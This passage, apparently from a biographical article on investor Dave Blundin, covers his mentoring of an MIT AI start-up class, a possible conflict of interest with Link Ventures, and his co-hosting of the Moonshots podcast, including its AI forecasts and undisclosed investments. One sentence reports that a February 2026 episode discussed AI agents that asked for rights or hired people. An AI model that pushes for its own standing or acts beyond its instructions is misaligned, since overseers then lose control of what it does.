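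Other documents suggest that Blundin stayed involved in a less formal role. The plans for fall 2023 and spring 2024 include him among the expected mentors and speakers, and the LIDS notice for fall 2024 lists him as one of several "leaders", separately from the three instructors. He may have taught sessions in any of these terms. MIT's own pages support the description that he co-taught the class in spring 2023 and has mentored its students. They list no formal appointment for him, whereas Link's website lists Werner as a visiting lecturer.

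### What the students do

*AI Venture Studio (MAS.664)*, MIT's plan for the spring 2024 course, described a term of about three months. Students would form teams of five to eight, meet mentors every week after class and present their progress at a midterm review. By the end of the term, they would have to build a minimum viable product, the simplest version a customer could use. Teams would also receive seed money as they reached milestones.

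The term ended in May 2023 with a Demo Day, where 14 teams competed for seed funding. Each team had three minutes to present and two to answer questions, and about 30 investors and executives scored them. One leading project was a voice assistant for police and other public safety workers. Another was a system for running medical trials and similar experiments without exposing participants' data.

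Teams have since become smaller and the technical work more demanding. *AI Venture Studio*, MIT's plan for fall 2025, called for three to five students per team, a working prototype and evidence of customer interest. For fall 2026, the class planned teams of two or three and gave half its weight to building AI agents, programs that carry out multi-step tasks. AI coding tools probably made this possible, since a small team can now build in a term what once needed a larger one.

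Blundin's biographies put enrolment at "over 90" in early 2024 and later at about 100. MIT's course pages don't give a total, but the numbers are plausible, since fourteen teams of five to eight students would total 70 to 112.

### Start-ups from the class and Link's conflict of interest

According to the class website, several organisations came out of the course, including the health software company Dimagi, the mental health company Ginger and the non-profit PathCheck Foundation. They were already listed on MIT's spring 2023 course page, *AI and Web3 for Impact*, so they predate Blundin's teaching. The claim that about a quarter of students go on to start ventures also predates it, since the Media Lab was making that claim in 2022. The fall 2026 website uses a looser standard than starting a company, with almost 25 percent of students said to turn their projects into "innovative products".

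There is no documented case of Link investing in a project from the class. None of the 28 projects from the fall 2022 and spring 2023 Demo Days shares a name with a company in Link's staff biographies, its founders' testimonials or Founder Lodge's list of Link's deals. Comparing names could miss a start-up that changed its name or a small, unannounced investment.

The conflict could arise even without a completed deal. Link looks for founders at MIT, and Blundin, Werner and Fachler have all worked with students in the class, so they can see ideas and judge teams before rival investors do. A student might find it hard to turn down an offer from someone who helps run the course, or hesitate to tell that person about a competing offer. If Link saw a team every week and then declined to invest, other investors might take that as a bad sign.

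Some features of the class reduce these risks. Mentors from more than a dozen venture firms have taken part, so students can meet Link's competitors. Rob Fisher of Cogo Labs was only one of about 30 judges in spring 2023. In most terms, the official instructors have been MIT faculty with no position at Link.

MIT's general policy requires staff and others acting on its behalf to avoid conflicts of interest. The class website lists no rule on whether instructors and mentors may invest in students' companies, or whether they must wait until grades are final. A rule on both points, with a public list of any investments, would deal with most of the potential conflict.

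## Co-hosting Moonshots and speaking about AI, to December 2026

Peter Diamandis launched the technology podcast Moonshots in October 2022 as "Moonshots & Mindsets", according to My Podcast Data's *Moonshots with Peter Diamandis*. His XPRIZE Foundation offers prizes for solving hard technical problems, and he runs the Abundance Summit, a yearly conference for executives.

### From guest to co-host

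The first episode that clearly featured Blundin was #162, published on April 4, 2025, but he may have appeared on the show a year earlier. Singularity University's *Member Q&A with AI Faculty* lists him on a panel at the 2024 Abundance Summit with Emad Mostaque, the founder of Stability AI, and Guillaume Verdon, who runs the chip company Extropic. Episode #97, dated April 11, 2024, was an audience question session from an Abundance Summit AI panel. RDCO's *AI Panel Discussion Pt. 2* (2024), a summary by a company that publishes notes on podcasts, names Mostaque, Verdon "and others" as speakers. All three probably cover the same session.

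Blundin began appearing regularly in May 2025, when he was on three episodes in two weeks. Before then, Diamandis usually discussed the news with Salim Ismail, the founding executive director of Singularity University and founder of the consultancy OpenExO. The table counts the episodes whose published notes name Blundin. The first row comes from Metacast's *Moonshots with Peter Diamandis* (2025), the second mostly from a later Metacast list with the same title, and the third from Moon.fm.

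| Period | Numbered episodes | Episodes naming Blundin |
|---|---|---|
| January to May 22, 2025 | 30 (#144 to #173) | 4 |
| November 2025 to February 2026 | 29 (#205 to #233) | At least 19 |
| August to September 17, 2026 | 10 (#282 to #291) | 9 |

The middle figure is a minimum because some notes mention only "the hosts" or "the mates". By February 2026 the venture firm Andreessen Horowitz was calling Blundin a regular co-host.

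Blundin and Diamandis probably knew each other through XPRIZE before they worked together on the podcast. XPRIZE's biography of Blundin describes him as a member of the organization's "Innovation Board". It mentions EverQuote's Nasdaq listing, so it dates from after June 2018. It probably predates the 2024 summit, because it leaves out Exponential Ventures (XPV), a name Blundin was using by then.

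The notes to episode #162, reproduced in Play Podcasts' *Moonshots with Peter Diamandis*, instead list Blundin as a member of XPRIZE's board of directors. A board of directors governs an organisation, while an innovation board more often advises it or raises money. Blundin may have held both seats, but XPRIZE's biography of him confirms only the one on the Innovation Board.

The two men also had a business connection by 2024. Singularity University's panel list shows Steve Brown as affiliated with both XPV and PHD Ventures, the Diamandis company that publishes the podcast. Blundin spoke on a panel about investing in AI at the next Abundance Summit in March 2025, a few weeks before #162, according to Singularity University's *2025 Abundance Summit*.

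### Format and audience

Most episodes with Blundin follow a format called "WTF Just Happened in Tech". Diamandis introduces recent news, mostly about AI, and the panel argues about what it means for business and society. The panellists, who call themselves "the mates", are usually Diamandis, Blundin, Ismail and Alexander Wissner-Gross, who founded the company Reified. Mostaque often joins them, as he did for a live episode at the 2026 Abundance Summit, listed in Singularity University's *Moonshots Podcast Live Episode*. Episodes usually last one and a half to two and a half hours, and some are devoted to listeners' questions.

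Blundin speaks as someone who funds start-ups and sits on boards, and he also does interviews. In January 2026 he and Diamandis questioned Elon Musk for almost three hours (#220), without Ismail or Wissner-Gross. Two months earlier they had interviewed Eric Schmidt, Google's former chief executive, at one of John Werner's Imagination in Action events (#207). In May 2025 Blundin interviewed Diamandis himself before an audience at Link Ventures (#175).

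Musk, Schmidt, the investor Cathie Wood and Microsoft's AI chief, Mustafa Suleyman, all appeared on the show within three months. This guest list is better evidence of the show's reach than its introduction, which describes it as "the number one podcast in AI and exponential technology". The introduction, transcribed in StationLM's *Moonshots with Peter Diamandis*, gives no audience figure, and few other podcasts would claim "exponential technology" as their category.

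Episode titles can be misleading. The title of #286, from September 2026, includes "Anthropic Proves Fermat's Last Theorem", but Andrew Wiles proved that theorem in the 1990s. Anthropic published the first complete computer-checked version of a proof. *Safely scaling multi-agent teams with Claude Fable 5.2* (Anthropic, November 2026) describes this work.

The notes also vary in how they describe Blundin. The notes to #162 repeat the claim that at least five of his companies reached *valuations* above $100 million. Six weeks later, the notes to #172 stated that five had exceeded $100 million in *revenue*. This is a much stronger claim, since investors often value a young company at many times its yearly sales. EverQuote has passed $100 million in revenue, but there is no published evidence that four others have. The change may be a copying mistake.

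### What OpenAI was worth

Blundin's best-documented argument on the show is about the price of OpenAI, the developer of ChatGPT. In April 2025 it was raising money at a valuation of $300 billion, with the Japanese investment group SoftBank as the main backer. According to RDCO's *Moonshots EP 162* (2025), Blundin thought the scale of the AI revolution justified the price. He added that nobody knew whether the companies building foundation models, the large general-purpose models behind products like ChatGPT, would win. DeepSeek, a Chinese developer, had just disrupted the market with its own models.

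Ismail said he would not invest at $300 billion, though he warned people not to bet against SoftBank's founder, Masayoshi Son. Blundin answered that SoftBank might not need a tenfold return on OpenAI. He said the stake could anchor a group of 20 to 30 investments in "vertical" AI companies, which build products for a single industry, and that the main returns would come from those investments.

Suppose, to use invented numbers, that an investor puts $30 billion into OpenAI and $1 billion into each of 25 smaller companies. If OpenAI doubles in value, the investor gains $30 billion. If the smaller companies rise fivefold on average, the investor gains another $100 billion on a smaller investment. The weak point is that an investor could buy the smaller companies without owning any of OpenAI, so the OpenAI stake has to help, for example by giving the smaller companies early access to OpenAI's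 models or by attracting better founders to SoftBank.

The argument also matches Link's investments in companies such as Kintsugi and Farsight. Blundin may have invested this way because he believed the argument, but he also stood to gain if other investors came to agree with him.

The valuation has held up so far. In October 2025 investors bought shares from OpenAI's employees at a valuation of $500 billion, a paper gain of about two-thirds in six months. It is still unclear whether OpenAI will be a lasting winner. Its revenue reached $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026, but its adjusted operating loss was $10.9 billion, according to *OpenAI revenue hits $10bn a quarter as its adjusted losses widen* (The Next Web, November 2026). OpenAI has also delayed its stock market listing, a subject of #291, so its shares do not have a public market price yet.

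### Artificial general intelligence

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) usually means AI that matches people across most intellectual tasks. The inventor Ray Kurzweil has long predicted that it will arrive in 2029. When Kurzweil came on the show in January 2026 (#223), he said forecasts now differed by only three or four years, with 2029 at the late end, and that some people thought AGI had already arrived.

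Blundin offered a test instead of a date. According to RDCO's summary (2026), he was waiting for an AI to call and say it was working on its own project. A few minutes earlier, Kurzweil had said that there is no scientific test for consciousness, and Wissner-Gross had countered with experiments that measure self-awareness in models.

Blundin's test is about initiative, not skill. A model can score full marks on every exam and still do nothing until a person gives it a task. It is hard to tell whether the initiative is the model's own. If an engineer instructs an AI agent to choose a project and telephone someone about it, the call would show only that the agent had followed instructions.

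This problem became practical within weeks. On February 5, 2026, the show discussed OpenClaw, an open-source agent, and debated what to make of agents that asked for rights or hired people (#227). Some of these agents were already close to making the kind of call Blundin described, though people had set them up and instructed them. Blundin gave no deadline, so his remark cannot be judged right or wrong as a forecast.

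Blundin is not among the speakers named in the title of "Our Updated AGI Timeline" (#212, December 2025), though such titles can suggest that the panel shares one forecast. StationLM's machine-made summary, *Moonshots with Peter Diamandis*, lists the idea that AGI's arrival was moving up to 2026 among an episode's themes, but does not attribute it to a particular panellist.

### Predictions for 2026

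The panel made more specific forecasts in December 2025, though few of them can be traced to Blundin.

Episode #215, with Blundin, Ismail and Wissner-Gross, had "Corporate Collapse in 2026" in its title, though Metacast's summary uses milder wording, significant corporate disruption. The panel argued that AI had become good enough at office work that companies would have to retrain staff and change their business models quickly. By August 2026 the show was discussing why only 4 percent of companies were cutting jobs because of AI (#284). "Collapse" was wrong for most companies in the first eight months of the year, although a company can be in trouble without cutting jobs, and disruption may come later.

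A week after #215, the panel recorded its predictions for the coming year (#217). The summary by RDCO (2025) includes a "100x quantization thesis" that is relevant to the cost of computing. RDCO does not name the speaker, though Blundin is the most likely one given the claims about his early work on quantization.

It is unlikely that quantization alone could save that much:

- **Memory:** Developers often store a model's weights as 16-bit numbers. Cutting them to a single bit, the lowest practical limit, reduces memory 16-fold. A 100-fold reduction would leave 0.16 bits per weight.
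- **Arithmetic:** The circuitry needed to multiply two numbers grows roughly with the square of their length in bits. Going from 16 bits to 4 therefore reduces it about 16-fold, and going to 2 bits about 64-fold. A 100-fold reduction requires about 1.6 bits, for both the weights and the signals passing through the network.

Many models already run at 8 or 4 bits, so much of this saving has already been made. A 100-fold fall in cost is more plausible if it also includes gains from smaller models, better training and faster chips. Moonshots episode #231, in February 2026, later covered a 400-fold drop in the cost of solving ARC-AGI-1, a set of visual puzzles, and #283 discussed Chinese models that were 100 times cheaper. Neither figure isolates the effect of quantization.

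Wissner-Gross's forecasts are the easiest to check because he named particular tests, including FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 97.6 percent on its hardest tier in September 2026, according to QbitAI's *The last high wall of AI mathematics has fallen!* The best score when that tier came out in July 2025 was about 5 percent. On mathematics, at least, the panel's general expectation of very fast progress was right.

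### Jobs, start-ups and abundance

The 2024 panel recorded as #97 discussed the "one-person unicorn", a company worth $1 billion with a single employee. Its reasoning started from the economist Ronald Coase's argument that firms exist, rather than buying every service from outsiders, because finding, hiring and checking outsiders also costs money. If an employee can do a job for $900, and an outsider charges $800 but costs another $200 to find and supervise, the firm will use the employee. If AI cuts the $200 to $20, the outsider becomes cheaper and the firm can shrink. The panel discussed a rise in outsourcing from 5–10 percent to 25–50 percent by 2050.

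Blundin took up the investor's side of this at the 2025 summit. Masters of Scale's *From Abundance Summit* describes how he and Anjney Midha of Andreessen Horowitz discussed start-ups that grow fast on less capital, and whether their rising valuations made sense. A small early investment from a firm like Link goes further in such companies, but founders who need less money can also turn investors away.

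In February 2026 the panel discussed AI chief executives, after Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, had raised the idea of handing the company to an AI successor (#230). StationLM's *The AI CEO Arrives*, a machine-generated summary that mistakes Blundin for the author Dave Asprey, notes that he spoke about how the chief executive's role would change and how institutions would struggle to govern the result. Company law is one obstacle, because it places duties on human directors and officers, whom shareholders can sue or remove.

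The show's broader theme is abundance, the idea that technology can make things so cheap that they stop being scarce. Diamandis presented it at Link in May 2025 as one of four "mindsets" for founders, and RDCO's *Moonshots EP 175* (2025) describes Blundin as reinforcing the message.

That November, Blundin and the others said they expected AI to widen the gap between rich and poor even as prices fell, unless someone acted to prevent it (#208). Suppose a company pays workers $40 to complete a task, and AI then does it for $1. If competition pushes the price down to $2, customers get most of the benefit. If the company can still charge $38, its owners keep nearly all of it, while the workers lose their income. Cheap AI also does little to lower the price of things that nobody can produce more of, such as land in a crowded city.

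### Safety and regulation

The panel has discussed AI safety often, but there is little evidence of where Blundin stands. In November 2025 (#209) it covered the danger of AI-assisted biological weapons and described safety as a "Red Queen's race", meaning that defences have to keep improving just to keep pace with the threats.

In February 2026 Ben Horowitz, a co-founder of Andreessen Horowitz, joined the panel to discuss whether anyone could or should pause AI (#232). He recounted telling an official in the Biden administration that regulating AI meant regulating mathematics (Horowitz, Diamandis and colleagues, *Ben Horowitz*, 2026). But governments can regulate what companies do with mathematics, as they have with the export of encryption software.

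By September 2026 a possible AI slowdown had become a main subject. One episode was titled "Should we slow down AI progress?" (#288), and another covered efforts at the leading laboratories to slow the race (#291). The published notes list the topics but not each panellist's answers. XPRIZE's phrase about applying technology "carefully and thoughtfully" is the closest thing to a statement of Blundin's own position in these sources, but it is too general to show whether he would support a pause, a licensing law or neither.

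### "Solve Everything"

The panel presented a paper called "Solve Everything" in #230, on February 13, 2026. StationLM's summary names "Alex" as first author, clearly meaning Wissner-Gross despite getting his surname wrong, and Diamandis as co-author. It lists Blundin only as a co-host. The episode's title calls it "our" paper, which could suggest that all the panellists wrote it, but there is no other evidence that Blundin helped to write it or signed it.

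The paper's goal is abundance by 2035. It proposes aiming very capable AI at chosen problems through large, ambitious projects, or "moonshots", until whole fields of research "collapse", apparently meaning that their open problems become routine work for computers. The best support for this so far comes from mathematics. In September 2026 the show covered OpenAI's solution of a famous problem about the equations of fluid flow (#287). But progress in mathematics is weaker evidence of what will happen in medicine or energy by 2035, because a computer can check a proof soon after an AI writes it, while a new drug still needs trials in patients and a new power station still has to be built.

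### The fund and the advertisements

From at least November 6, 2025 (#205), episode notes included the line "Apply to Dave's and my new fund", with a link labelled as a landing page for Link Ventures. "My" refers to Diamandis, so the line describes the fund as partly his, but Link's website does not. "Apply" is most likely meant for founders seeking money, though it could also be meant for people who want to invest.

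The invitation to apply to the hosts' own fund still appeared in #286, on September 5, 2026, but not in #287 to #291. The heading above it was "My companies" through #285 and "This episode is brought to you by" in #286. The notes include no explanation, but the invitation may have been removed because it fits badly under a heading for sponsors.

The old heading did not reliably show who owned what, since the same list included a promotion from Google. It also included Blitzy, the AI coding company with ties to Link. All ten episodes from August and September 2026 advertised Blitzy, including an interview without Blundin. The new heading makes clear that this is advertising, but the notes do not mention Blitzy's connection to Blundin's firm.

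Other panellists have similar interests. StationLM's summary of #230 calls Physical Superintelligence, which aims to solve physics with AI, a portfolio company of Wissner-Gross, so he may have mentioned the connection on air. When the company's chief executive, Matt Pines, was a guest in #285, the notes included his job but not the connection. Ismail is a partner in Exponential Venture Capital, a name easily confused with Blundin's Exponential Ventures. Diamandis has a share in the Link fund, so all four regular panellists have money or work tied to technology investing.

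The notes identify Blundin as the founder of Link Ventures, so listeners can tell that he is an investor. They also state that opinions on the show "do not constitute Financial, Medical, or Legal advice", but they do not disclose which of the companies discussed the speakers have stakes in. A short list of holdings in each episode's notes would provide that information.
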